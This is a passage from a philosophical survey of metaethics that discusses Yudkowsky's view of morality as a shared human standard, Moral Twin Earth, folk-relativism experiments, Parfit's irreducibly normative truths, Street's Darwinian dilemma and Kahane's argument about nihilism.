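Commenters on the 2013 essay also compare morality to language. Suppose all humans had always spoken a single language and called it "the Language". If aliens arrived speaking a language of their own, philosophers would argue about whether the aliens had the Language, because the term could mean our language in particular or any language at all. "Morality" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean the values we hold or whatever values a creature holds. The paperclip maximiser has a morality only in the broader sense.

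Yudkowsky and the relativist can therefore agree on all the facts about the child, the heap and the two species. They disagree about whether we may call the Pebblesorters wrong without adding "by our standard". Yudkowsky thinks we may, because we have no reason to use the Pebblesorters' standard instead. But a Pebblesorter could make the same case with a "p" in front of each moral word, saying that p-rightness is fixed, that humans are p-worse, and that human morality is p-arbitrary. Yudkowsky's theory gives no reason independent of both standards to favor his case over the Pebblesorter's.

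He might reply that the symmetry is harmless because it applies to evidence too. A creature that believed everything written in yellow ink could call the ink "y-evidence" and accuse us of ignoring it. But that creature will eventually read a yellow sign saying that a frozen lake is safe to walk on, and the ice will break regardless of what the creature counts as evidence. The Pebblesorters face no such test, because they come to no harm by caring about heaps. The symmetry is therefore more troubling in ethics than in science, at least for anyone who hoped that "right" would refer to something every rational agent had to respect.

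### Moral Twin Earth

In the 1950s, R. M. Hare imagined a missionary landing on an island of cannibals. The missionary uses "good" for people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals use a similar word for bold men who collect many scalps. Hare thought they would still disagree, because both use their word to commend people. If the two words simply had different meanings, the missionary and the cannibals would have nothing to argue about.

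The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a more careful version of this case in a series of papers from the early 1990s onward. They borrowed Twin Earth from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet just like ours except that its lakes contain a different liquid, XYZ. Its inhabitants use "water" to refer to XYZ, so when they say "water is XYZ", they don't contradict an earthling who says that water is H₂O.

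Horgan and Timmons then imagined a Moral Twin Earth. On Earth, they suppose, people's use of "right" ultimately follows whatever has the best consequences. On Moral Twin Earth it follows a set of rules about duty, because the people there feel guilt more readily and sympathy less. Both populations use the word to guide their choices and think it matters a great deal. If a doctor could save five patients by killing one, and this would have the best overall results but break the rules, an earthling would say it was right and a twin would say it wasn't. If "right" works like "water", both are correct and don't disagree, because they mean different things by the word. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong, and that the two really disagree.

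They first raised this objection against a kind of naturalist realism on which moral words refer to whatever properties causally regulate their use, and later raised it against Jackson. It also applies to Yudkowsky. If each population's brains or opinions determine what its moral words refer to, the earthling and the twin refer to different standards.

One reply, Stevenson's, is that the two sides' attitudes clash even if their claims don't contradict each other. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) add that people often argue about how to use a word because something important depends on how it is used. Two sports fans who know everything about a racehorse can still argue about whether it is an athlete. Each may be using the word correctly in their own sense while disputing which sense their community should adopt. This explains how the earthling and the twin could have a serious argument.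 Like Stevenson's reply, though, it doesn't explain why each thinks the other has said something false.

Janice Dowell objects that the Moral Twin Earth example isn't good evidence. Speaking English gives us some authority about what English words mean, but the twins speak a different language that happens to sound like ours. Our impression that their word "right" means the same as ours could be as unreliable as a guess about a foreign language we have never learned. Her warning about the semantics is fair, but if we met the twins, we would still have to decide how to translate their word. "Right" would be a natural choice, because their word plays the same part in their lives as ours does in our own.

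Some realists argue that both populations' moral words have the same meaning because words tend to refer to the more natural divisions in the world. Both populations could then be referring to real rightness, even if one is badly mistaken about it, and so they would disagree after all. But this argument works only if one moral standard is more natural than the others, and someone who relies on a shared human standard has given up that claim.

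The impression of disagreement also gets weaker as the other party becomes stranger. The twins have guilt, praise and blame, so it is natural to call their system a morality. The Pebblesorters have a standard that guides their whole lives, but it seems odd to call it a mistaken theory of ethics rather than an obsession with heaps. A paperclip maximiser may have nothing we could translate as "right". Horgan and Timmons's example therefore most strongly challenges what a theory like Yudkowsky's says about humans, or near-humans, whose values don't converge, and is a much weaker challenge to what he says about Pebblesorters.

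### What cooperation would extend to aliens

One possible argument against the symmetry is that human morality isn't only about human tastes. A commenter on *Is Morality Given?* suggests that our values may approximate the best solutions to problems of cooperation. Those solutions would suit intelligent species in general, so aliens might share some of our values.

Game theory offers some support for this. Suppose two traders meet repeatedly, and each can be honest or cheat. If both are honest, each gains 3. If both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the other gets nothing. After every meeting there is a probability *d* that they will meet again. Each trader is honest until the other cheats, and cheats from then on. Someone who stays honest can expect a total of

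3/(1 − *d*),

while someone who cheats at the first meeting can expect

5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Honesty does at least as well if *d* is one half or more. This result holds whatever the gains are, whether loaves of bread, heaps of 13 pebbles or paperclips. It is true regardless of anyone's attitudes and useful to almost any agent that has to deal with equals.

However, this mathematics gives the aliens only part of our morality. The Space Cannibals already know that keeping promises benefits them, and they keep theirs. This prevents their society from collapsing, but they still kill for fun when no oath forbids it. The same mathematics also supports many different arrangements, including some in which a few members of a group do most of the work because the others would punish them if they stopped.

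The weak gain the least from cooperation based on mutual advantage. In 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not apply to them because it depended on mutual advantage. The child on the track is in much the same position, since she can't reward or punish the passer-by, and he may never see her again. An alien that valued cooperation only for its own gain would have no reason to save her unless someone else was watching. We might be in her position if the aliens were powerful enough not to need us.

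The commenter also recognises that nothing in the universe makes these solutions valuable in themselves. A Pebblesorter can keep a treaty for a thousand years because peace is good for heaps, but it would have no reason to keep the treaty if breaking it became better for heaps. Most humans care about at least some other people for their own sake, and no theorem about repeated trading shows that an alien must do the same.

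### What people say about aliens

Philosophers often claim that ordinary people take morality to be objective. If so, most people should say that an alien who approves of murder is mistaken. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) reported six studies that tested this.

Their participants, mostly university students, read about people who did terrible things. In one story, a man named Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. In another, a man tries out a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. The students learned that a classmate thought the act was wrong and somebody else thought it was permissible. Depending on the condition, this second judge was another classmate, a member of an isolated warrior tribe called the Mamilons, or an extraterrestrial called a Pentar. Pentars have no interest in love or happiness and only want the universe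 to contain more equilateral pentagons. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong.

When both judges were classmates, the students tended to agree that one of them must be wrong. They agreed less when the second judge was a Mamilon, and tended to disagree when it was a Pentar. Students in Singapore showed the same pattern as students in the United States. The second judge's distance didn't have this effect on disagreements about non-moral facts, so politeness to strangers doesn't explain the pattern. Sarkissian and colleagues concluded that people have no fixed commitment to objectivism and that their answers depend on how different a perspective they are considering. In the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010), Joshua Knobe, one of the researchers, linked this to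 earlier findings about personality and age, and suggested that people become more relativist the more they engage with other points of view.

Sousa, Allard and Piazza (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, offered a different explanation. They think people are objectivists about harm they see as unjust. Students may have assumed that the Pentar didn't fully understand what the killer had done, perhaps because a Pentar has no idea what a child's death means to humans. If so, they excused the Pentar's answer without accepting that killing a child could be right for anyone. Sousa and colleagues found support for this explanation in two studies. Their objection matters here because the philosophical puzzle is about minds that fully understand the killing and approve of it.

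Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe (2018) used similar stories and asked about disagreement separately from error. Many participants said the two judges disagreed but denied that at least one had to be incorrect. This partly supports Horgan and Timmons, since people do see disagreement even between judges whose moral views differ greatly. But it undermines the inference from disagreement to a shared meaning that makes one side's claim false.

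Other research suggests that people's answers vary with the topic as well as with the judge. Pölzler reinterpreted four early studies and concluded that most people are pluralists, meaning that they are realists about some moral issues and anti-realists about others. The wording of the questions is a problem in many of these studies. In a 2008 study that Pölzler and Wright describe, the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked whether a moral statement was true, false or "an opinion or attitude". Both a realist and someone who thinks moral truth depends on culture could reasonably choose "true".

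Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to avoid such confusions with a new design that explained the possible positions more carefully. Most of their participants denied that there were objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought moral truth depended on their own beliefs or their culture's. This goes further than Sarkissian and colleagues' result, because these participants gave anti-realist answers without having to imagine an alien.

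Goodwin and Darley (2012) found that people regarded a moral belief as more objective when they thought more people shared it. They could be treating agreement as evidence of an independent truth, as they would if ten witnesses gave the same description of a thief. If so, the finding may offer less support for a shared human standard than its defenders might hope.

The experiments are most awkward for the error theorist, because if many people don't think a Pentar is mistaken about Horace, they may never have meant "wrong" to carry authority over every agent. But a student who circles a 2 on the questionnaire may still be outraged at the Pentar, and may not have decided whether "must be wrong" refers to its reasoning or its character. The student's answer, however we interpret it, doesn't show whether the Pentar has a reason to stop Horace.

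## Whether values need a ground outside valuers

The British philosopher Derek Parfit would have said that the Pentar has a reason to stop Horace, whether or not it cares about children. In *On What Matters* (three volumes, 2011–2017), Parfit held that some claims about reasons are true whatever anyone wants. He called these truths irreducibly normative, meaning that we can't restate them as facts about psychology or physics. If there were no such truths, he thought, nothing would matter, and he, Henry Sidgwick and W. D. Ross would have wasted much of their lives. For Parfit, a shared human standard could not replace these truths, because the fact that all humans care about something is only a fact about humans.

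### Future agony

One of Parfit's main arguments is about a man who knows that he will be in agony next week and could easily prevent it. The man knows all the facts, including what the agony will be like, and has thought about them carefully. He still has no desire to avoid it, and it won't interfere with anything else he wants. The argument runs like this:

1. Everyone has a reason to avoid future agony.
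2. If people's reasons depended only on what they want now, or would want now after informed deliberation, this man would have no reason to avoid his agony.
3. So people's reasons don't depend only on that.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit had described an even odder man, who cares about his own pain as much as anyone does, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. He knows that the operation will hurt as much as it would on any other day, and that he will be the one who feels it. Parfit thought this was irrational, even though the man had made no mistake about the facts.

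The American philosopher David Sobel replies that both men will want the agony to stop once it starts. If a person's future desires can give him reasons now, a theory based on desires can accept the first premise. But each man would then have a reason that nothing in his present outlook supports. If a desire he doesn't yet feel can give him a reason, why can't the child's desire to live give the passer-by one? A subjectivist can answer that the later desires will be the man's own, but the man doesn't now care that they will be his.

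Street rejects the first premise instead. She argues, as she does about Caligula, that the man who ignores Tuesdays seems irrational to us mostly because we picture someone like ourselves. She has a point, because almost everyone we meet wants to avoid agony, so we get little practice in separating its badness from people's dislike of it. Still, many people will be more confident that the man has a reason to avoid agony than they are in any theory about where reasons come from.

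The argument is weaker against a fixed human standard. By that standard, the man's agony is bad whatever he wants now, just as killing is still wrong after the pill. Yudkowsky and Parfit could agree that it would be better for the man to prevent the agony. They would disagree about an alien in the same position, because Parfit thought even a creature with none of our values has a reason to avoid its own agony.

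### Truths like those of mathematics

Parfit thought that claims about reasons could be true without describing any part of reality, a view he called "non-realist cognitivism". Unlike Plato, he did not believe in a realm of values beyond nature. His model was mathematics. There is a prime number between 6 and 10, although it has no location in space. Parfit thought the question of whether numbers also "really exist" in some deeper sense was too unclear to answer. He thought that basic truths about reasons, like those of arithmetic, are necessary and that people know them by thinking. Someone may have to feel pain to understand the word "agony", as a child may have to handle pebbles to understand "3", but neither then needs experiments to know such truths.

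If Parfit is right, there are no strange objects for Mackie's queerness argument to target. Critics think Parfit avoids the argument too easily. W. V. Quine held that we are committed to the existence of whatever must exist for our best theories to be true, so if one of those theories includes reasons, we have to count reasons among the things that exist. T. M. Scanlon instead holds that each subject has its own standards for settling what exists. In mathematics, for example, a proof settles whether there is a prime between 6 and 10, and there is no further question about whether that prime exists.

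Even if Scanlon is right, mathematics may be a worse model than Parfit hoped. In Euclid's geometry, only one line through a given point can be parallel to a given line, while in hyperbolic geometry there are infinitely many. Mathematicians don't have to choose, because each geometry is true of its own structures. Justin Clarke-Doane argues in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) that this tolerance would not settle practical questions, because we would still have to decide what to do. If truths about reasons don't require anything extra to exist, neither do truths about "p-reasons", the considerations that count for Pebblesorters. Parfit would say that reasons matter and p-reasons don't, but the Pebblesorter would make the parallel claim that p-reasons "p-matter".

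Parfit also accepted that moral truths cause nothing. A psychopath could know that cruelty is wrong and still be cruel, and Parfit said that the wrongdoing would still matter. His view therefore gives little support to the hope that an intelligent machine would discover morality for itself and behave well. That hope requires that moral truths exist, that any sufficiently capable mind can find them, and that finding them would change what it does. Parfit argued at length only for the first.

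### The third volume

Parfit worried about disagreement more than many realists do. He thought that if informed and careful people would still disagree deeply under ideal conditions, none of them could be confident of recognising normative truths. In the second volume of *On What Matters*, he treated several opponents as if their theories implied that nothing matters. Many of them replied in *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2017), edited by Peter Singer. In his third volume, Parfit tried to show that two of them, Peter Railton and Allan Gibbard, largely agreed with him.

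Railton, a naturalist, thinks that rightness could be the same property as, say, minimising suffering, even though the words have different meanings. Parfit had argued that this would make morality trivial. If the two were one property, we would learn from "acts that minimise suffering are right" only that acts that minimise suffering minimise suffering. Railton answered that some concepts specify a role, and that we can discover what fills it. Heat is whatever melts solids, turns liquids into gases and causes certain sensations, and physicists made a real discovery when they found out what does this. The concept of what we have most reason to do has a role in deliberation, so learning which natural property fills that role would also be a discovery.

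Mark Schroeder, in *What Matters about Meta-ethics?*, argues that Parfit's objection assumes its conclusion. It works only if a substantial moral claim has to attribute a property different from any natural one, and naturalists deny this. Andrew Sepielli, who reviewed Singer's collection, also rejects the objection but thinks it has some basis, since people who fear that the world contains no value won't be reassured by a new description of things they already knew it contained.

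Parfit and Railton reconciled their views by distinguishing two ways to count properties. On the first, which Jackson uses, two descriptions pick out the same property if they apply to the same things in every possible situation. On the second, different descriptions pick out different properties, so having equal sides and having equal angles are two properties of triangles, even though the same triangles have both. Rightness could be identical to a natural property on the first count and distinct from it on the second. Railton said that he and Parfit were speaking different dialects of a common language.

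Gibbard is an expressivist. On his view, a woman who thinks she ought to leave a party is settling on what to do, not describing a special feature of leaving. Parfit suggested that they could both accept a combined view, on which when we call a fact a reason to act, we tell people to weigh it in favour of acting and also claim to be getting it right. Gibbard was friendly to this, but he took what Parfit called non-natural properties to be concepts of properties, and what Parfit called normative facts to be true thoughts. When Gibbard says that he is getting it right, he may only be expressing another attitude. If so, he and Parfit agreed on the wording but still disagreed about what it meant.

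The agreement also weakened the idea of external grounding. People who want a ground for value outside valuers usually want the world to contain something more than atoms and attitudes, but Parfit ended up insisting that the moral truths he defended add nothing of that kind. He and Railton could agree about which acts are right in every possible situation and about everything the world contains, which makes it hard to say what they would still disagree about.

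### Whether anything matters without Parfit's truths

In "Nothing 'Really' Matters, but That's Not What Matters", her contribution to Singer's collection, Street argues that Parfit treats two separate claims as one. She accepts that there are normative truths but denies that any of them hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. On her view, the child's life matters to the passer-by if that follows from his practical standpoint. Saying that it "really" matters would add only that it matters from no standpoint at all, and she thinks we don't need that.

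Parfit would answer that Street has changed the subject. To say that a man's stamps matter to him means only that he cares about them, but when we say that the child's life matters, we mean that people have reason to care about it. Street can also accept this distinction, since on her view the man may be wrong about what his own values give him reason to do. But she can't say that everyone must have a reason to care about the child, and Parfit would regard that claim as the important one.

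Schroeder tries to show that Parfit would not have wasted his life even if he had been wrong about metaethics. He argues roughly as follows:

1. *Reasons and Persons* is one of the last century's most important contributions to progress in ethics.
2. Progress in ethics is one of the things that matter most.
3. Parfit wrote *Reasons and Persons*.
4. Nobody wastes a life in which they make one of a century's most important contributions to one of the things that matter most.
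5. So Parfit didn't waste his life.

Some metaethical theories would undermine these premises. If nothing matters at all, as a thoroughgoing error theorist thinks, the second and fourth can't both be true. If moral claims only express feelings, as some philosophers thought in the 1930s, there may be no such thing as progress in ethics. But Schroeder's own theory is compatible with all four premises. He thinks we can explain what it is for something to matter in terms that don't mention value. He is more confident that some things matter than he is in this theory, and would give it up if it implied that nothing did.

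Parfit believed that the theory does imply this, so Schroeder's argument wouldn't have persuaded him. But the argument does show that we can't refute a naturalist just by pointing out that things matter, since she may be as sure of that as Parfit was. Gibbard adds, in response to Parfit's fear of a wasted life, that we may have good reasons to want our moral inquiries not to be hopeless, but these don't give us reason to believe that the inquiries aren't hopeless.

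Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher, gives the most direct answer to whether anything really matters. He calls his view quasi-realism. He is an expressivist, but he tries to show that people who make moral claims can still speak of truth, knowledge and error. Sepielli reports that Blackburn's reply to Parfit relies on a comparison with probability. Someone who says a coin has an even chance of landing heads may be expressing her degree of confidence rather than describing a hidden feature of the coin. She can still give evidence for her claim and later admit that she was wrong.

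On Blackburn's view, "Does the child's suffering really matter?" is itself a moral question. We answer it by thinking about the child's suffering, and anyone who does that will say yes. Whether it would matter even if nobody cared is another moral question, about a world full of callous people. Blackburn disapproves of callousness in that world too, so he says the suffering would still matter. He passes the pill test in the same way, because he judges what people do after taking the pill by his current attitudes.

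Parfit wanted to know whether those attitudes are correct, and Blackburn treats this as one more moral question. He says that admitting I might be wrong means admitting that I might change my mind if I became better informed, more sensitive or more coherent. Andy Egan found an awkward consequence. Other people could hold a false moral belief that would survive every improvement they would accept. But if being wrong means that improvement would change my mind, I can't suppose that I hold such a belief myself. Blackburn's account therefore seems to let each person rule out, in their own deepest values, a kind of error that everybody else's could contain.

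Larry Temkin, another contributor to Singer's collection, thinks Parfit overlooked many possibilities between his own view and nihilism. Values might depend on minds, apply only to some creatures, or be ones that could have been different. That would make them weaker than Parfit wanted, but they might still be much better than nothing. A shared human standard would be one of these possibilities. We could use it to show that Horace was wrong, even though it would not bind the Pentar.

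### The Darwinian dilemma

Street has a further reason for rejecting attitude-independent values, which is that she can't see how we would know about them. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives an argument with these main steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. According to realists, some evaluative truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes.
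3. Either this influence has some relation to those truths or it has none.
4. If it has none, most of our value judgments are probably wrong.
5. If it has one, it must be that our ancestors had more descendants because they could grasp the truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
6. So realists must accept either widespread scepticism or bad science.

To support the first premise, Street points out that people almost everywhere think they should stay alive, look after their children and return favours. Creatures who thought the opposite would have walked off cliffs and attacked their young. She claims that selection worked on simple tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and not on inherited beliefs about what one ought to do. These tendencies later influenced what people said once they could talk about reasons. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel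 they should kill other males' offspring, and our considered moral opinions would probably differ too. Street admits that such claims are speculative and says that her conclusion depends on them.

The fourth premise covers a realist who sees no connection between selection and value. Street compares him to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides carry his boat. He might arrive, but only by luck. The realist may reply that people can correct their values by reasoning, since they have thought about ethics for thousands of years. Street answers that we can test a value judgment only against other value judgments, together with the ordinary facts. If selection distorted nearly all our value judgments at the start, we have been correcting bad judgments with other bad ones.

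The fifth premise addresses realists who think evolution helped us see what is valuable, as it helped us see predators. The comparison fails because a value judgment can help someone leave descendants whether or not it is true. Believing that she should feed her children helps her do so by making her feed them, while believing that there is a leopard in the tree helps her survive because there is one. Street compares value judgments like this to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Since we can explain why these judgments spread without mentioning independent truths, she thinks that simpler explanation is better.

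If Street is right, constructivists don't have this problem. They hold that evaluative truths follow from what people value, which would explain why people are fairly good at recognising them. A defender of a fixed human standard can give a similar explanation, because evolution helped to determine which standard humans have in mind when they say "right".

Realists have questioned whether those are the only two options. Enoch suggests that because survival is, on the whole, good, the values that selection gave us are roughly correct, since they help us to survive. This would hold even though moral truth had no influence on our ancestors. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that if a value claim such as "pain is usually bad" is true, one side of the dilemma does realists no harm, and if it is false, the other side does them none. He concludes that Street adds nothing to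 the doubts they already had. Both replies depend on the truth of a value judgment that evolution might have led us to accept even if it were false.

Parfit gave two replies. One was that evolution also produced our ability to reason, which Street's argument relies on. The other was that some of our beliefs, such as the belief that everyone's well-being matters equally, seem not to have helped anybody to reproduce. But such a belief could be a by-product. Evolution gave people a strong dislike of their own pain and a habit of treating like cases alike, and together these could lead someone to think that all pain is bad. They don't have to, since an egoist who thinks everybody should look after himself also treats like cases alike.

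### Chappell's reply

In *Knowing What Matters*, Chappell (2012) argues that Parfit conceded too much. If evolution didn't cause our moral beliefs, then upbringing, culture or something else did, and none of these is a moral truth either. Chappell thinks the realist should deny that such causes are in themselves a reason for doubt, because what matters is whether they gave us the right beliefs. If we met aliens who were kind to one another and hated cruelty, we would conclude that whatever shaped them had shaped them well, and he thinks we can judge ourselves the same way.

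This is circular, as Chappell acknowledges. He borrows an example from Parfit in which a despot orders someone to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the time. Nobody could do this, but the clock might still be right. Likewise, a realist can't prove her values correct to a complete sceptic. She only has to show that, given what she already believes, she has no reason to abandon them.

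Street answers that a realist who says this is like someone who insists, without checking, that she has won the New York Lottery, because there are countless consistent sets of values, including Caligula's, and only one can be completely correct. Chappell replies that we expect a lottery ticket to lose because we know the draw gives every ticket the same chance. He thinks pain is far more likely to be bad than good, and sees no reason to start with equal odds, since no draw decided whether pain is bad.

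A little probability theory shows where they disagree. Let *B* be the claim that pain is bad and *G* the claim that it is good, and let *E* be the fact that evolution has led people to think it is bad. According to Bayes' theorem,

P(*B* | *E*)/P(*G* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *B*)/P(*E* | *G*)] × [P(*B*)/P(*G*)].

If moral truth has no effect on evolution, *E* is just as likely whether pain is good or bad, so the fraction in the first brackets is 1. Learning about evolution should therefore leave someone's odds that pain is bad unchanged, whether they began at 99 to 1 or at even odds. Chappell is right that the evolutionary story doesn't lower the realist's confidence by itself. But the story also implies that the realist can't raise her confidence by noticing how bad pain seems to her, so she needs some other source for the odds she started with.

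Chappell thinks some minds are better fitted to the truth than others. A well-fitted mind takes the badness of pain as a starting point, just as it takes past sunrises as evidence that the sun will rise tomorrow. Few people lose confidence in the next sunrise because a mind could take past sunrises as evidence against it, and he sees no reason to treat ethics differently. He accepts that we are lucky to have minds that work properly, but thinks this luck no more undermines what we know than the luck of a good education does.

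Sepielli asks why ethics should be held to a lower standard than eyesight. We see tables and chairs because light bounces off them into our eyes, and we would trust our eyes less if we had no such explanation. Street wants a similar explanation of how people detect value, and her own theory provides one. Chappell has to say that ethics is more like our most basic rules of reasoning than like eyesight. But a Pebblesorter could say the same about its own starting points. Chappell admits that mistaken views can have the same structure as correct ones, but he doesn't think this should trouble people who hold the correct ones.

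Chappell also argues that constructivism contradicts itself. Many realists believe that they ought not to torture people even if they came to value torture above everything else. If this belief withstands scrutiny from a realist's standpoint, constructivism implies that it is true. But constructivism also implies that anyone who coherently valued torture above everything else ought to torture people. Street accepts that to avoid this contradiction, she has to show that the realist's belief doesn't withstand scrutiny. This is hard to show, since the belief seems consistent. She could say instead that what someone ought to do is always relative to a standpoint, but then she couldn't claim that realists are wrong by their own standards.

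### Gods and stone tablets

If values had a source outside all human beings, the dilemma that Trisel raised for a universe with preferences would apply to that source too. In Plato's original version, Euthyphro tells Socrates that the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious. Socrates points out that the gods' love then can't be what makes the acts pious, so Euthyphro still hasn't explained what piety is.

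Theists who reply that a loving God could not command cruelty still have to say what makes his love good. The philosopher William Alston compared God to the metal bar that once defined the metre. In his view, things are good to the extent that they resemble God, and no further standard makes God good. But we can ask whether kindness is good because God is kind, or whether God is good partly because he is kind. If a cruel being had created the universe, few of us would want to use that being as the standard.

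The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who bases morality on a will or a command. Parfit didn't, so he could choose Euthyphro's answer. If there are gods, they love the rescue because it is right, and it would still be right if there were no gods.

Socrates' question is just as awkward for people who base morality on human attitudes. Do we approve of the rescue because it is right, or is it right because we approve of it? A simple subjectivist has to choose the second answer. Yudkowsky has a better answer, which is that the rescue is right because the child will live, and we approve of it for the same reason. Our approval isn't part of that reason, and only explains why a child's survival belongs to the standard we call "right". Parfit would say that no such explanation is needed, because anyone who understands what the child would lose can see that the child's survival matters.

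In *The Moral Void*, Yudkowsky asks his readers to imagine that morality is written on a stone tablet somewhere in the structure of the universe, and that they read it and find the words "Pain Is Good". He expects that they wouldn't start hurting people. He then asks what they would have liked to find written on it, and suggests that they might just do that. If we would follow the tablet only when it matches the values we already hold, it isn't the source of those values.

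A realist can reply that we should revise our values if a true tablet contradicts them. People have been badly wrong about slavery and the treatment of animals. If, according to the tablet, a chicken's pain matters as much as a person's, some readers would be shocked, but they might conclude that they had undervalued chickens. We refuse to believe "Pain Is Good" because we are more certain that it is false than that the tablet is reliable. We would react the same way to a tablet that read "2 + 2 = 5", and this wouldn't show that arithmetic depends on us.

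Many realists add that basic moral truths are necessary. If pain is bad, it is bad in every possible world, so a tablet inscribed with "pain is good" would be false. On this view, asking what we should do if pain were good is like asking how to share out five apples if 5 were an even number.

That answer shows that the tablet is impossible if pain really is bad, but someone who isn't certain which moral claims are necessary truths can still ask the question. Mathematicians often work out what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be necessarily false. The philosopher Matthew Bedke makes a similar point against realists who believe in non-natural values. Suppose we discovered that the non-natural facts favoured pain. If we changed our behaviour to match them, we would be doing something terrible to people for the sake of facts that have nothing to do with how they feel. If we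 refused, we would be admitting that we didn't care about the non-natural facts.

The same argument can be made against the shared standard. Suppose scientists work out what all of humanity would value after perfect reflection, and the answer is "Pain Is Good". Most of us would suspect a mistake in the procedure. Even if they convinced us that there was none, we might still refuse to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky could say that the result no longer represents the standard we actually have, but a realist could equally say that the tablet no longer represents the moral truth. Both would therefore reject some answers from the source they have named.

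### Joshua and General Lin

Some people do change their judgments when an authority tells them to. In the 1960s, the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 Israeli schoolchildren, aged 8 to 14, the Bible's account of the fall of Jericho, in which Joshua's army kills the men, women, children and animals in the city. He asked them whether Joshua and the Israelites had acted rightly. Sixty-six per cent approved completely, 8 per cent approved in part and 26 per cent disapproved completely. Not all of the disapproval was humane, since one child complained that Joshua had destroyed property the Israelites could have kept.

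A control group of 168 children read the same story, except that a General Lin replaced Joshua and the events took place in an ancient Chinese kingdom. Only 7 per cent approved and 75 per cent disapproved. The massacre was the same, so the difference must have come from who carried it out and what the children already believed about him.

Tamarin was studying prejudice, and his results are disturbing evidence of it. They don't show whether religion or patriotism had more influence, because Joshua was both a prophet's successor and a national hero, and the new version removed both. They also prove very little about metaphysics. A realist can say the second group saw a moral truth that loyalty kept the first from seeing. A subjectivist can say both groups shared a standard and the first misapplied it. Someone who thinks God's commands make acts right could even say the first group was correct.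 The study does support Yudkowsky's practical worry, since a child who believes the tablet is infallible may stop thinking about the people in the city.

### If there were no value at all

Suppose that the critics of realism are right about the world and Parfit is right about what "matters" means. Kahane, in *If Nothing Matters*, sets out the result:

1. Nothing matters objectively.
2. For something to matter is for it to matter objectively.
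3. So nothing matters.

Few philosophers accept both premises, but each has able defenders. Kahane asks what would follow if the conclusion were true. R. M. Hare once had a young Swiss guest who read Camus and fell into despair because he thought that nothing mattered. Hare told him that to say something matters is to express concern about it, and got him to admit that he was concerned about many things, which cheered him up. Parfit thought that Hare should have told him instead that suffering does matter. If the argument above is sound, the guest was right that nothing matters, and both Hare and Parfit were wrong.

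On this view nobody has a reason to do or feel anything, so the guest had no reason either to despair or to carry on as before. Kahane thinks many philosophers miss this. Mackie, for example, rightly said that the lack of objective values is no good reason to give up our ordinary concerns, but if there are no reasons at all, there is no reason to keep them either. Some error theorists recommend keeping morality because it is useful. This makes sense if only moral claims are false, but not if nothing has any value, because then being useful has no value either.

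Kahane argues that someone who really believed that nothing matters would stop believing that his children's happiness matters, or his own, just as someone who stops believing in witches stops believing that his neighbour is one. Such a person would probably also lose many of his concerns, because we usually lose interest in things we come to regard as worthless. Olson thinks that error theorists can keep their moral beliefs in everyday life, because strong emotions would bring those beliefs back. Kahane doubts that this would work for someone who had thoroughly accepted that nothing matters.

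If nihilism is true, it can't be bad, and neither can believing it. But if it is false, a person who believes it might stop caring about things that do matter. Kahane concludes, in the style of Pascal's wager about God, that we have reason to avoid believing in nihilism. This argument isn't evidence that nihilism is false, and he doesn't claim that it is.

Kahane's prediction is most plausible for concerns that rest on a judgment of worth. A scholar who decides that her subject is worthless may stop working on it. Other concerns seem to need no such judgment. A dog looks after her puppies without any opinion about their value, and a father who became a nihilist might still run to his daughter when she screamed. Yudkowsky relies on such concerns when he expects his reader to pull the child off the track without any moral justification. Concern might not last, though, where we had to be persuaded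 to care. A nihilist may save the child in front of him but cancel his monthly payment to a malaria charity, because he started giving only after someone convinced him that distant children matter as much as nearby ones.
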